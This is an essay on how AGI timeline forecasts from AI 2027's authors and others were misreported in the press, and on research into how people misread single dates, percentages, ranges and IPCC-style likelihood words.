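| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

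The three men's 10% and 90% dates add a lot of information to their medians. Their 10% dates are within five months of each other, so they largely agreed on how soon AC might plausibly arrive. Their medians span 26 months. Their 90% dates span 40 years, because Kokotajlo thought AC was very unlikely to take more than a few years, while Lifland thought it could well take decades. Someone who heard only their medians, November 2027 and January 2030, would think the two disagreed by about two years.

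Kokotajlo's median for AC was now back in 2027, but AC is only the automation of coding, so this does not mean he expected the whole story to happen on schedule. He gave a 50% chance that the next milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), would arrive before 2029.

Two months later, Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, reported that in January Kokotajlo had revised his median for AGI "from 2027 to 2034". His median had actually moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and the clarification explaining this had been online for almost nine months. The article's next section gives 2034 as the date for superintelligence, not AGI. The headline's claim that he was pushing AGI back was also out of date by October, because the group had brought its dates forward in April and again in August.

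On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues published an update headlined "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, producing better AI that speeds it up further. The main trigger for the update was a report from METR, which estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration. The group calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the schedule in AI 2027. In August, even Kokotajlo's model-based distribution, the most aggressive of the group's, had put the chance of reaching that speedup by November at less than 4%.

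In this update, all the forecasters came to expect SAR in 2027 and gave TED-AI a 35 to 65% chance before 2028, absent a deliberate slowdown. The range presumably reflects differences between forecasters. Most of the simple extrapolations in the post put SAR in the second half of 2027, but one gave mid-2028. The authors said they had hurried to publish because of the urgency and that the modelling could contain mistakes, though they thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

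The headline conveys the urgency well, and "Looks Like" partly hedges the claim. But it leaves out the assumption that nobody slows down, and it doesn't distinguish a milestone the authors thought likely in 2027 from one they thought about as likely as not. A person who remembers AI 2027 as predicting superhuman AI in 2027 will probably take the headline to mean that this prediction has been revived. On the low end of the group's range, there was still a 65% chance that TED-AI would not arrive by the end of 2027.

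"After All" is also unfortunate because it implies that the authors had predicted 2027, given it up and then returned to it. Newspapers had reported something close to that in January, and the group had written a long post to correct them. The group did well to put both forecasts in bold near the top of the post, where journalists would easily see them, though the condition beside them was in plain type. In April 2025 the same kind of information had been in a footnote.

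Even after the update, one account of Kokotajlo's view turned a probability into a year. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) introduced a podcast conversation between Kokotajlo and Erdil. Patel reported that Erdil gave a probability of about 20%, and Kokotajlo more than 50%, that an intelligence explosion would produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. A few paragraphs later, Patel wrote that Kokotajlo "of course, expects superintelligence next year".

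The second statement doesn't follow from the first. It turns a probability above 50% by the end of 2028 into an expectation for 2027, and it refers to superintelligence, which goes beyond AI that outperforms human experts. Kokotajlo may have said something similar in the conversation, but the group's November forecast gave even TED-AI at most a 65% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. Patel must have been familiar with the subject, because he had interviewed Kokotajlo and Alexander when AI 2027 came out.

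Headlines gave the predicted date for AGI as 2027, then 2034, then 2027 again. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI moved less than half as much, from 2028 to the end of 2030 and then earlier by perhaps three years. That is still a lot of movement in 19 months, and a forecaster whose views shift that much should expect some confusion.

### What might have prevented the errors

Changing the website's default settings was easy and should have removed one source of confusion. The original label was accurate, but visitors looking for a date have little reason to check whose parameters produced it, especially when the project has one well-known leader.

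Journalists are harder to blame for comparing a mode with a different statistic. A reporter needed either the old medians or the new mode to make a proper comparison in early January, and the group hadn't put those where a reporter would look. The Independent's reporter knew that 2027 was the most likely year but still got the comparison wrong, because there was no new most likely year to compare it with. A short table in the December announcement, giving each forecaster's mode and median for the same milestone before and after, would probably have helped more than another warning about uncertainty. The group published such a table in January, after the articles were out.

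Some of the mistakes came from carelessness, and a table would not have prevented them. The Independent's article quoted Kokotajlo saying "around 2030" but still gave 2034 as the revised prediction. Voss made a mistake despite having the clarification and two later updates available. Inc's headline got the scenario's plot wrong.

The authors had the most control over the impression that they were confident about 2027, because they chose the title. They also chose the November headline, after months of dealing with the title's consequences.

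The articles listed in the authors' clarification don't show how often the press misreports AI forecasts. The authors picked them because they objected to them, so accurate coverage wouldn't appear on the list. Nobody asked the million early visitors what they thought the authors' forecast was, and many of them may have understood that they were reading a story about one possible future.

AI 2027 was also published in only one version, so its reception can't show how readers would have responded to a date range. A scenario with "2028 to 2031" on the cover might have misled fewer people, but it might have reached far fewer, and the Vice President might never have read it. Measuring the effect of the format would require showing the same forecast in different forms to different people and asking them what they believe.

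## How people read single numbers, percentages and ranges

The most relevant experiment varied the year of an AI forecast but not its format. In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults. Some read that experts predicted "transformative AI" would put many kinds of jobs at risk by 2026, some by 2030 and some by 2060, while a control group got no date. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the date made almost no difference to the policies people supported. Only the 2060 version significantly raised their worry about losing work, perhaps because it seemed more believable.

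Everyone who was given a date in that experiment was given a single year, so the experiment can't show how people would have read a median or a range. Other researchers have tested such formats with weather forecasts, election odds and official statistics, but not with AGI forecasts, so their results are only indirect evidence of how people would read a forecast such as "50% by 2030".

### A chance heard as a prediction

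People sometimes read a statement about what might happen as a statement about what will happen. Joslyn and Savelli (2021), in *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users*, call this the "deterministic construal error". For example, someone who sees a range of possible temperatures for tomorrow may think the two ends are the daytime high and the overnight low. The paper is mainly about charts, but people can make the same error with words and numbers.

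Ranges can still be useful to people without training. In three experiments, Savelli and Joslyn (2013, *The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non‐Expert Users*) asked people to estimate temperatures and decide whether to take precautions. Some were given a single-number forecast, and others were given a range and the probability that the temperature would fall inside it. Those given the range were more decisive and better at spotting unreliable forecasts, and they expected a narrower spread of outcomes.

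That last result suggests that people don't fully believe a single number. They add their own margin of error, and without guidance they make it wide. Readers who see "AGI in 2030" will presumably add a margin too, but they can't base it on past misses, as they can with weather forecasts. They might allow a year or two either way, which is far too little for a distribution as wide as the lognormal example in the first section.

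Forecasters themselves sometimes report a probability as a flat prediction. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take human experts eight hours or more. The median expert gave a 50% probability that this would happen in 2030 or earlier. In the heading above this result, the institute wrote that experts "predict" AI will reach that level by 2030, although the median expert thought it just as likely to take longer.

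"50% by 2030" invites the same mistake, because it mentions only the half of the forecast in which AGI arrives. A fuller version would be:

> AGI is as likely to arrive after 2030, or never, as it is to arrive by the end of 2030.

This wording makes it harder to remember one half and forget the other. It also makes clear whether "by 2030" means by the start or the end of that year. In the lognormal example, the chance is 41% by the start of 2030 and 50% by the end.

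### A percentage of what?

A percentage can also mislead people who understand percentages if they don't know what it is a percentage of. In autumn 2002, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, asked 750 people in New York, Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens what that forecast meant. The options were rain in 30% of the region, rain for 30% of the time, and rain on 30% of days like tomorrow.

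When meteorologists forecast a 30% chance of rain tomorrow, they mean that at least a little rain falls on the next day in three out of ten cases when conditions are like today's. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers surveyed chose this answer, but only a fifth to a third of the people in the European cities did. The most common answer there was that it would rain 30% of the time. One person in Milan called a percentage of days "most absurd". People who thought the 30% referred to time or region also took the forecast to mean that it would definitely rain for a while or somewhere.

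Gigerenzer and colleagues argue that people misunderstand percentages when they aren't told the reference class, the set of cases that the percentage refers to. They describe a psychiatrist who used to warn patients that Prozac carried a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. Many patients thought this meant something would go wrong in 30–50% of their sexual encounters. The psychiatrist meant 30–50% of patients, and later told them that three to five out of every ten people who took the drug had such a problem.

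The misreading may not much affect what people do about rain. When the researchers asked how high the chance had to be before people would take an umbrella on an hour's errand, the average was 56% among those who chose days, 54% among those who chose time and 51% among those who chose region. The misreading would matter more for AGI, because someone who thinks AGI is certain and only its extent is in doubt will plan differently from someone who thinks it may not come.

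AGI also lacks an obvious reference class, because there is no series of years like 2028 to count. Readers of "30% by 2028" will have to find something else. Several people in New York and Berlin thought the rain forecast meant that three out of ten meteorologists expected rain. The equivalent mistake is even easier with AGI, since surveys of experts are common and "30%" could really be the share of experts who expect it by then. A better version might be:

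> There is a 30% chance that AGI will exist by the end of 2028 and a 70% chance that it will not. Out of ten forecasts given a 30% chance, about three should come true.

The second sentence uses the forecaster's other forecasts as the reference class, which helps only if there are enough of them for someone to check. A young woman in Athens used imagined lives instead: "If we had 100 lives, it would rain in 30 of these tomorrow." That works for an event that can happen only once, although some readers may find it odder than the percentage alone.

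Readers are unlikely to learn what AGI percentages mean just by seeing more of them. Newspapers and broadcasters in Amsterdam had been giving chances of rain since 1975, and most people there still misunderstood them. People who had been exposed to such forecasts for more of their lives were more likely to choose the right answer, but the correlation was only 0.2.

A summary can also give a probability without saying exactly what event it refers to. *Introducing LEAP*, an announcement of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. In that scenario, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer. A reader objected that this summary misreported the survey, and it did leave out a qualification. The fuller version was a 23% chance that AI would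 "most closely" mirror the rapid scenario rather than the slow or moderate one. AI could be closest to the rapid scenario without doing everything in it.

### A chance mistaken for an amount

A person may know which event a percentage refers to and still confuse the event's probability with its size. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, tested this by showing 4,151 members of an American survey panel forecasts for an imaginary Senate race. Some saw a candidate's projected vote share, some saw the candidate's chance of winning, and some saw both.

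With polling errors of about two points, a candidate expected to get 55% of the vote has an 87% chance of winning, so the two figures described the same race. People who saw the 55% expected the candidate to get 56.5% of the vote on average, while people who saw the 87% expected 64.6%, which would be a landslide.

Some people copied the chance of winning as their estimate of the vote share. Among those who saw only the chance of winning, 8.6% gave an estimate within one percentage point of it, compared with 2.1% of those who saw both figures. But copying can't explain the whole difference. If 8.6% of the people who saw "87%" had answered 87%, the rest would still have expected about 62.5% of the vote on average. Most of them seem to have understood that a chance of winning isn't a vote share, but thought such a high chance required a much bigger lead than it does.

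A high probability of AGI could give a similar impression of size. Readers who see "80% by 2040" may conclude that AI will be doing 80% of jobs by then, or that it will be far beyond human ability. The risk is probably greatest when the milestone has a percentage of its own. The test for TED-AI involves automating 95% of remote jobs, so a forecaster could easily write "a 50% chance of AI that can do 95% of remote jobs by 2030". It would be clearer to keep only one percentage in the sentence:

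> There are even odds that, by the end of 2030, AI will be able to do nearly all remote jobs.

The exact definition can follow in the next sentence. The experiment also suggests giving both quantities separately if readers are likely to want both. If a forecaster says how likely AGI is by 2030, and then how much work AI will probably be doing by then, readers are less likely to confuse the two numbers.

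Westwood and colleagues also found that people pulled probabilities towards 50%. Those who read that the candidate had an 87% chance of winning put it at 69.9% on average. They may have had good reason, since election forecasters had been overconfident about Hillary Clinton in 2016. If readers treat AGI forecasts the same way, they will distort the highest and lowest probabilities most, taking a 10% chance of AGI within a year as more likely than that and a 90% chance by 2045 as less likely.

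### What people imagine inside a range

A range such as "2027 to 2050" avoids some of these problems, but it doesn't show which years are more likely. Dieckmann and colleagues gave people ranges for various quantities and asked what they thought the distribution looked like. According to the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, about as many people thought all the values were equally likely as thought the middle ones were more likely. More numerate people tended to think the middle values were more likely, and a few people thought the two extremes were the most likely.

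An AGI forecast given only as a range can mislead readers, even those who assume the middle is most likely. Kokotajlo's January 2026 forecast had an 80% interval of roughly 2027 to 2050 and put the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 at 50%. Readers who saw only the interval and treated every year in it as equally likely would have put that chance at 17%. Those who imagined a bell curve would have expected AGI around 2039.

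Other readers may take one end of a range as the answer. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of the research, describes an experiment by Johnson and Slovic about a chemical in drinking water. Participants read that the risk of cancer was most likely 1 in a million, but could be as low as zero or as high as 10 in a million. About half thought the highest number was correct. The sample was not representative, so that share is only a rough guide.

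People may favour the end of a range that fits what they already believe. In later work, Dieckmann and colleagues found that people's motives and worldviews affected how they read ranges, even after allowing for numeracy and intelligence. Given "2027 to 2050", a sceptic could focus on 2050 and someone already worried about AI could focus on 2027, and both would think the forecaster agreed with them.

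Some readers will also take the ends of a range as limits, and researchers can encourage this without meaning to. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, showed people a British unemployment figure with a "minimum" and a "maximum". These were the ends of a 95% interval, so the true figure could lie outside them. An 80% interval for AGI leaves out 20% of the probability rather than 5%, and that 20% may include the chance that AGI never comes.

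In another experiment, some people saw a range half as wide and others saw one twice as wide. All three ranges described the same estimate, but the narrow one had about a 68% chance of containing the true figure and the wide one 99.99%. The participants didn't know this, and the width made no significant difference to how uncertain they thought the figure was, probably because they had no idea what a normal range would be.

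In the same way, AGI forecasters can change how wide a forecast looks. In the lognormal example, the 80% interval runs from 2027 to 2044 and the 50% interval from 2028 to 2035. Someone who saw both ranges without the percentages would think the second came from a forecaster who knew much more, but both come from the same distribution.

Dieckmann and colleagues did find a partial remedy. When they added a best estimate and a confidence level to the range, fewer people thought that every value was equally likely or that the extremes were the likeliest. For a forecast like Kokotajlo's, this would give something like:

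> There is a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2030 and an 80% chance that it arrives between 2027 and 2050. There is a 10% chance that it arrives before 2027 and a 10% chance that it arrives after 2050 or never.

It is much longer than "2027 to 2050", and the last sentence may be too much for a headline. But the median is hard to leave out, because readers can't tell from the ends of the range that half of the probability falls in the first four years.

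### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Forecasters might fear that readers will trust them less if they admit how little they know. Van der Bles and colleagues tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people in total. Participants read a statistic with no stated uncertainty, with a numerical range, or with a sentence saying that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure could be higher or lower. They rated how uncertain the number was and how much they trusted it and its source.

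The table shows the pooled effects, in standard deviations, compared with giving no uncertainty. A standard deviation measures how much individual answers vary. Researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small and one of 0.8 large.

| Rating | Numerical range | Verbal statement |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

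The range slightly reduced trust in the number, which is reasonable, and had no clear effect on trust in the source. The verbal statement reduced trust in both more. It didn't indicate how large the uncertainty was, so this isn't quite a comparison between numbers and words. Words such as "likely" are different because they suggest a degree of probability.

Adding a very small hedge, such as "estimated" or "around", to a figure didn't reduce trust, but people didn't notice any uncertainty either. So "AGI around 2030" will probably sound much like "AGI in 2030". A range without a central figure also did worse than a range with one, lowering trust in the number by about a third of a standard deviation. This is another reason to avoid giving "2027 to 2050" on its own.

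The researchers then ran a test on the BBC News website in October 2019. Some readers saw that unemployment had risen to 3.9%, and others saw "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Of the 1,531 readers who answered the questions, those who saw the range thought the figure was slightly less certain, but they trusted it, the statisticians and the journalist just as much as the other readers did. The respondents had chosen to take part and about three-quarters were men, so they may not have been typical of the public.

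AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, concluded from these experiments in its *Paper Summary* that expressing uncertainty numerically to the public is "fine". This goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because the experiments tested uncertainty about present facts, such as how many people are out of work. People may react differently to uncertainty about the future, which more careful counting can't remove.

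In May 2020, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues showed 2,309 British adults either the number of COVID-19 deaths a day in the past week or a projection for the coming week (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, 2023). The projection was 591 deaths a day, and some people also saw a range of 371 to 1,081, which, like most AGI forecasts, extended further above the central estimate than below it. The range did not significantly reduce trust in the numbers or in the people who produced them. In a larger study of a current COVID-19 statistic, with 10,519 people in 12 countries, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale and had no significant effect on trust in the source.

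A week is much shorter than the period an AGI forecast covers. Kerr and colleagues also mention another COVID-19 experiment, however, in which people who saw a forecast of deaths as a range expressed less trust in scientists than people who saw a single number.

Newer research mostly supports the view that stating uncertainty does little harm. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, combined 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust in the source. Of these, 23 found no significant effect. However, only seven studies were free of major methodological problems, and most studies used invented communicators. A well-known AGI forecaster with admirers and critics could get a stronger reaction.

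The average may also hide effects that cancel out. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, ran experiments with about 1,600 people on vaccines and extreme weather. Stating uncertainty lowered people's trust in evidence that fitted their existing beliefs and raised their trust in evidence that went against them. If the same is true of AGI, a forecaster who says "2030, but it could easily be 2050" will lose some trust among people who already expect AGI soon and gain some among sceptics. That could be worthwhile for someone trying to persuade sceptics.

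*Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty* reports parallel trials in Norway and the United States, in which people read a plain-language summary about wearing glasses to protect against COVID-19. Adding a margin of error made the summary seem less trustworthy to the Norwegians. The effect on Americans was much smaller and not statistically significant. Stating the uncertainty also made people less willing to wear the glasses, so a wide range of AGI dates might make readers less willing to prepare, even if they trust the forecast.

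A forecaster who expresses uncertainty could lose reach as well as trust. Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion*, found that science messages spread less online when they express uncertainty. A forecaster who wants people to repeat the uncertainty along with the date should therefore keep it short. The BBC's bracket took only four words, and an AGI forecast could use a similar one, such as "even odds by the end of 2030 (80% chance: 2027 to 2050)".

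## What the IPCC's likelihood words convey to readers

Many forecasters would rather write that AGI is "likely" by some year than give a percentage. The psychologist David Budescu wrote in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (2016) that people overwhelmingly prefer to express uncertainty in words. Words feel natural, and a precise number can suggest more knowledge than the speaker has. But "likely" may mean 60% to one reader and 90% to another, and neither will notice the difference.

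Some organisations try to solve this by publishing a list of words and the range of probabilities each one stands for. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science for governments, has such a list. Psychologists have tested it on thousands of people, and the results give some idea of what would happen if AGI forecasters adopted a similar list.

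### The two scales

Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, set out the likelihood scale:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors may also use "extremely likely" (95–100%), "more likely than not" (above 50%) and "extremely unlikely" (0–5%). The ranges overlap on purpose. An outcome with a 95% chance is both "very likely" and "likely", because "likely" covers everything from 66% up.

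The second scale, confidence, describes how well founded a finding is. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then combine the two ratings into a confidence level from "very low" to "very high". Confidence is different from probability, so someone can have very high confidence that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads.

IPCC authors should use likelihood words such as "likely" only when they have high or very high confidence in the underlying finding. If they understand a process poorly, they should just describe the evidence and the level of agreement. If they know only the direction or rough size of a change, they can state that and add a level of confidence where possible. If they can estimate a full probability distribution, they should publish it as a graph or a set of percentiles, including the tails.

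When there is enough information, Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a full distribution or a specific range, such as 90–95%, to the likelihood words. They also tell IPCC authors not to use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. An AGI forecast of "50% by 2030" can be ambiguous in the same way, since it could come from someone who has weighed a lot of evidence on both sides or from someone who has no idea.

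The IPCC is now writing its Seventh Assessment Report, apparently with the same scales. *Confident, likely, or both?* (Janzwood, 2020) noted that the system had not changed since 2010, despite criticism that authors applied it inconsistently. Uncertainty language was not among the twelve topics that the IPCC (2025) listed as cutting across the new report's volumes. The IPCC's *Background material* (2026) for a February workshop still cited the 2010 note as the basis for confidence statements. Outside experts were due to review the first draft of the physical science volume between August and October 2026 (IPCC, 2026), so any new scale would have to be introduced during drafting.

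### Readers pull the words towards 50%

Budescu and colleagues tested the likelihood words on Americans in studies published in 2009 and 2012. For a third study, published in 2014, they collected almost 11,000 valid responses from people in 24 countries, in 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports, such as one saying that heat waves will "very likely" become more frequent, and estimated the probability that each sentence conveyed. In every sample, their estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended.

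*Verbal probabilities*, a 2019 paper by Wintle, Fraser and colleagues that builds on this work, reports that participants in the 2012 study put "likely" at 54% on average and "unlikely" at 44%. The IPCC's definitions leave a gap of 33 percentage points between the top of "unlikely" and the bottom of "likely", but the participants' averages were only ten points apart.

Giving people access to the official table did not help. In the 2012 study, 21% of estimates fell within the IPCC's range when people saw only the words, and 19% when they also had the table. The share rose to 30% when the range appeared beside the word, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". In the 2014 study, the share was 27% with the table and 40% with the range in the sentence. People with a link to the table opened it only about one time in eight.

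Even when people could see the IPCC's numerical range for a likelihood word, most gave an estimate outside it. Some were probably reporting how likely they thought the claim was, rather than what they thought the IPCC meant, since answers varied with people's politics and their views on climate change.

Budescu also suggested changing the definitions to fit how people already use the words. He and other colleagues derived new cut-offs from the American answers and tested them on the Australian and British ones. About 40% of those estimates matched the new definitions, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. He recommended ranges that don't overlap and are always printed beside the word. Authors would be free to narrow a range when they know more, as in "likely (65–75%)".

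American intelligence agencies use a scale whose ranges don't overlap, on which "likely" means 55–80% and "very unlikely" means 5–20%. A 60% chance of AGI by 2030 would be "likely" in an American intelligence report but not in an IPCC one. An AGI forecaster who writes "likely" without a number leaves officials to apply whichever scale they know, if they know one.

Wintle and colleagues tested the American scale on 924 people, about half of them Australian. Each person read eight statements from intelligence reports and gave a lowest, best and highest estimate of the probability that the writers had in mind. The researchers varied where the official range appeared:

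| Where the official range appeared | Average overlap with the reader's range | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 32% | 59% |
| In a table behind a link | 39% | 64% |
| In a pop-up over the word | 40% | 65% |
| In brackets after the word | 66% | 82% |

The overlap figures measure how closely readers' ranges match the official ones, so an average of 66% doesn't mean that two-thirds of readers understood the word. For example, if a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 points they cover together, so the overlap is 53%. The last column comes closer to measuring how many readers understood the word, and it shows that many managed reasonably well without help.

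These readers did much better than the ones in the climate studies. The American scale is less confusing, and the participants had already signed up to hear about a larger research project, so they may have been unusually interested. But the formats ranked in much the same order, apparently because fewer than half of the people with the link or the pop-up used it, even though the instructions had pointed it out.

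Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that put numbers beside its likelihood words from 2004 to 2011, writing phrases like "very unlikely (1/10)". The staff objected at first that numbers, especially percentages, would make their judgements look like scientific measurements, but they got used to the practice. According to the man who introduced it, they also paid more attention to the judgements themselves.

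### Experts misread the scale too

One might hope that the people who write IPCC reports would at least agree among themselves. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, asked experts working on the Sixth Assessment Report to translate the terms into ranges of probability. In all, 346 experts opened the survey, though many skipped questions. The researchers counted a range as correct if it fell inside the official one:

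| Term and confidence level | Ranges that matched the guidance |
|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 20% |

This test is strict, since an expert who wrote "60–90%" for "likely" would have failed it despite understanding the word quite well. More worryingly, the experts mixed up the likelihood and confidence scales. A likelihood word has the same official range at every confidence level, but when the researchers replaced "high confidence" with "medium confidence", the experts gave wider ranges that were closer to 50%.

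Readers of AGI forecasts would probably do the same. Someone who sees "AGI is likely by 2035 (medium confidence)" could easily take "medium confidence" as a reason to lower the probability, although the forecaster has presumably already allowed for the weak evidence. Giving the probability as a number and then describing the evidence in a separate sentence would be safer.

### What "unlikely" suggests

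A reader can also get the number right and still take away the wrong message. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) compared "unlikely" with phrases such as "there is a small probability" in eight experiments with 4,150 people in total.

In the first experiment, 301 people in Britain read climate forecasts containing one of four phrases. They took all four to mean a chance of about 15–19%, with no significant difference between them, but they drew very different conclusions:

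| Phrase | Chose a reason why a flood would *not* happen | Thought the scientist disagreed with colleagues | Chose a sea-level rise outside the projected range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 91% | 53% | 61% |
| The likelihood is low | 86% | 35% | 40% |
| There is a small probability | 43% | 26% | 21% |
| There is a small possibility | 21% | 22% | 23% |

For the last column, people looked at a chart of sea-level projections and picked a value to complete a sentence such as "It is unlikely that the sea level will rise by…". Most of those given "unlikely" picked a value outside the projections.

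The second experiment repeated these tasks with 481 people and a simpler chart. This time 60% of those who read "unlikely" chose a rise that none of the models had produced, compared with 11% of those who read "a small possibility". People who passed a test on reading the chart made the same choice just as often, so confusion about the chart doesn't explain the difference.

The imagined panel discussion in those experiments may have encouraged people to think of scientists arguing, so for the third experiment the researchers put the phrases into newspaper headlines. They asked 414 people how many climate scientists out of 100 would agree. Estimates were more than one standard deviation higher for "a small possibility" than for "unlikely" when the headline was about warming in Australia, but only a fifth of a standard deviation higher when it was about falling rainfall in Africa.

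In the fourth experiment, 497 people saw either an "unlikely" outcome (such as warming of more than 2°C) or its "likely" opposite (warming of less than 2°C). The two versions were logically equivalent, but people thought that more scientists would agree with the "likely" one and that it rested on better evidence.

The fifth experiment is the most useful for AGI forecasters because it included a numerical range. Each of 802 people read one of four statements, all attributed to the IPCC:

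| Statement | Scientists out of 100 thought to agree | Readers who focused on the event happening |
|---|---|---|
| It is unlikely that warming will reach 3°C | 42 | 34% |
| There is a small probability that it will | 59 | 75% |
| There is a 10–33% probability that it will | 62 | 79% |
| It is likely that it will not | 40 | 39% |

The percentage did as well as the best wording. "Likely" did badly this time, apparently because the sentence also contained "not".

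The sixth experiment, with 873 people, found limits to the effect. "A small probability" made people think that more scientists agreed when the forecast was of relatively little warming. It made no significant difference when the forecast was of more warming than most participants expected, or when it was about winter rainfall. People were more concerned about climate change after reading "a small probability" than after reading "unlikely", but the fifth experiment had found no such difference. The remaining two experiments tested more phrases and gave results similar to the first two.

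Juanchich and colleagues recommend phrases such as "a small probability" for unlikely outcomes that have good evidence behind them. Climate scientists have good reason to follow this advice, since they don't want careful wording to create the impression of a dispute. But AGI forecasters do disagree, so readers who infer disagreement from "unlikely by 2028" are correct, and a phrase that makes the forecast sound more widely shared could mislead them.

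A better reason for AGI forecasters to avoid "unlikely" is that the word directs attention away from the event. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, people playing a computer game were less likely to evacuate when they read that a landslide was "unlikely" than when they read that there was "a small probability" of one. A government told that "AGI is unlikely before 2029" may stop listening, even if the forecaster means a one-in-four chance.

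### AGI forecasts in words

Kokotajlo's January 2026 distribution shows how much the IPCC's words would leave out. The percentages below add up the shares that Ord read off it for each presidential term, together with the median:

| Top-Expert-Dominating AI by | Chance | IPCC term |
|---|---|---|
| January 2029 | 28% | Unlikely |
| December 2030 | 50% | About as likely as not |
| January 2033 | 63% | About as likely as not |
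| January 2037 | 76% | Likely |

"About as likely as not" would have covered every date from roughly mid-2029 to 2033. Those four years matter a great deal to anyone deciding when to have a law ready. "Likely" would have covered every later date, including the dates after 2050 for which "very likely" was also correct.

In the table, the correct IPCC term for Kokotajlo's 28% chance of arrival by the end of 2028 is "unlikely", even though 2028 was his most likely year. Readers who interpret that word as people did in the sea-level task will think 2028 lies outside the range he took seriously. Nobody has tested this with dates, but the risk is clear enough that forecasters should write "a 28% chance" instead.

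Most people who talk about AGI don't use a fixed scale. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027". A month later, according to the Forethought essay on broad timelines, he wrote that AI would resemble a new country full of highly intelligent people "possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)".

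The two halves of the February version make claims of very different strength. "Almost certainly" is not an IPCC term, but it must mean about 95%, and perhaps 99%. American intelligence agencies reserve the phrase for the top of their scale, although Wintle and colleagues found that the public reads it as a lower probability than the agencies intend. Raising the figure from 95% to 99% cuts the chance of a later arrival fivefold, from one in twenty to one in a hundred.

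"Possibly" is compatible with almost any probability. It fairly describes a 10% chance, and a cautious speaker might use it for 60%. Suppose Amodei meant a 95% chance by the end of 2030, with whatever part of that 95% didn't fall before the end of 2027 spread evenly over the next three years. If "possibly" meant 10%, his median was mid-2029. If it meant 30%, his median was around the end of 2028, and if it meant 60%, it was before the end of 2027. Readers can't work out his median from the sentence, but they can tell that he thought a date after 2030 was very improbable.

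The January wording, "most likely to happen in 2026-2027", could mean that those two years held more than half of the probability, or only that they held more than any other pair of years. If he meant more than half, "possibly" a month later suggests he had become less confident, but under the other reading he may not have changed his mind at all. He also described the milestone differently each time, so the two statements may not be about the same thing.

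The sentence also puts the striking dates first and the bolder claim in brackets. Anyone shortening it will probably keep "2026 or 2027", which is the half that commits him to very little. A version with numbers would have been no longer:

> There is a 30% chance of this by the end of 2027 and a 95% chance by the end of 2030.

The 30% is only an illustration, since Amodei would have had to choose the figure himself. If he preferred not to, the public learned less about his view than it seemed to.

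Ord's proposal goes to the opposite extreme by stressing ignorance. He imagines explaining Kokotajlo's January distribution to a smart policymaker, who replies that the forecaster apparently has no idea when AGI will come, since it could be next year or six presidential terms away, with a one-in-five chance that it falls outside even that range.

This translates into probabilities much better than Amodei's sentence. It describes an 80% interval from about one year to about 24 years away, and allows for the possibility that AGI could arrive outside it. Presidential terms are also a natural unit for people in government. But the policymaker's summary leaves out the middle of the distribution, where Kokotajlo gave even odds by the end of 2030. Ord concedes that "no idea" understates how much the distribution tells us, though he still thinks it is a much better summary than "4 years".

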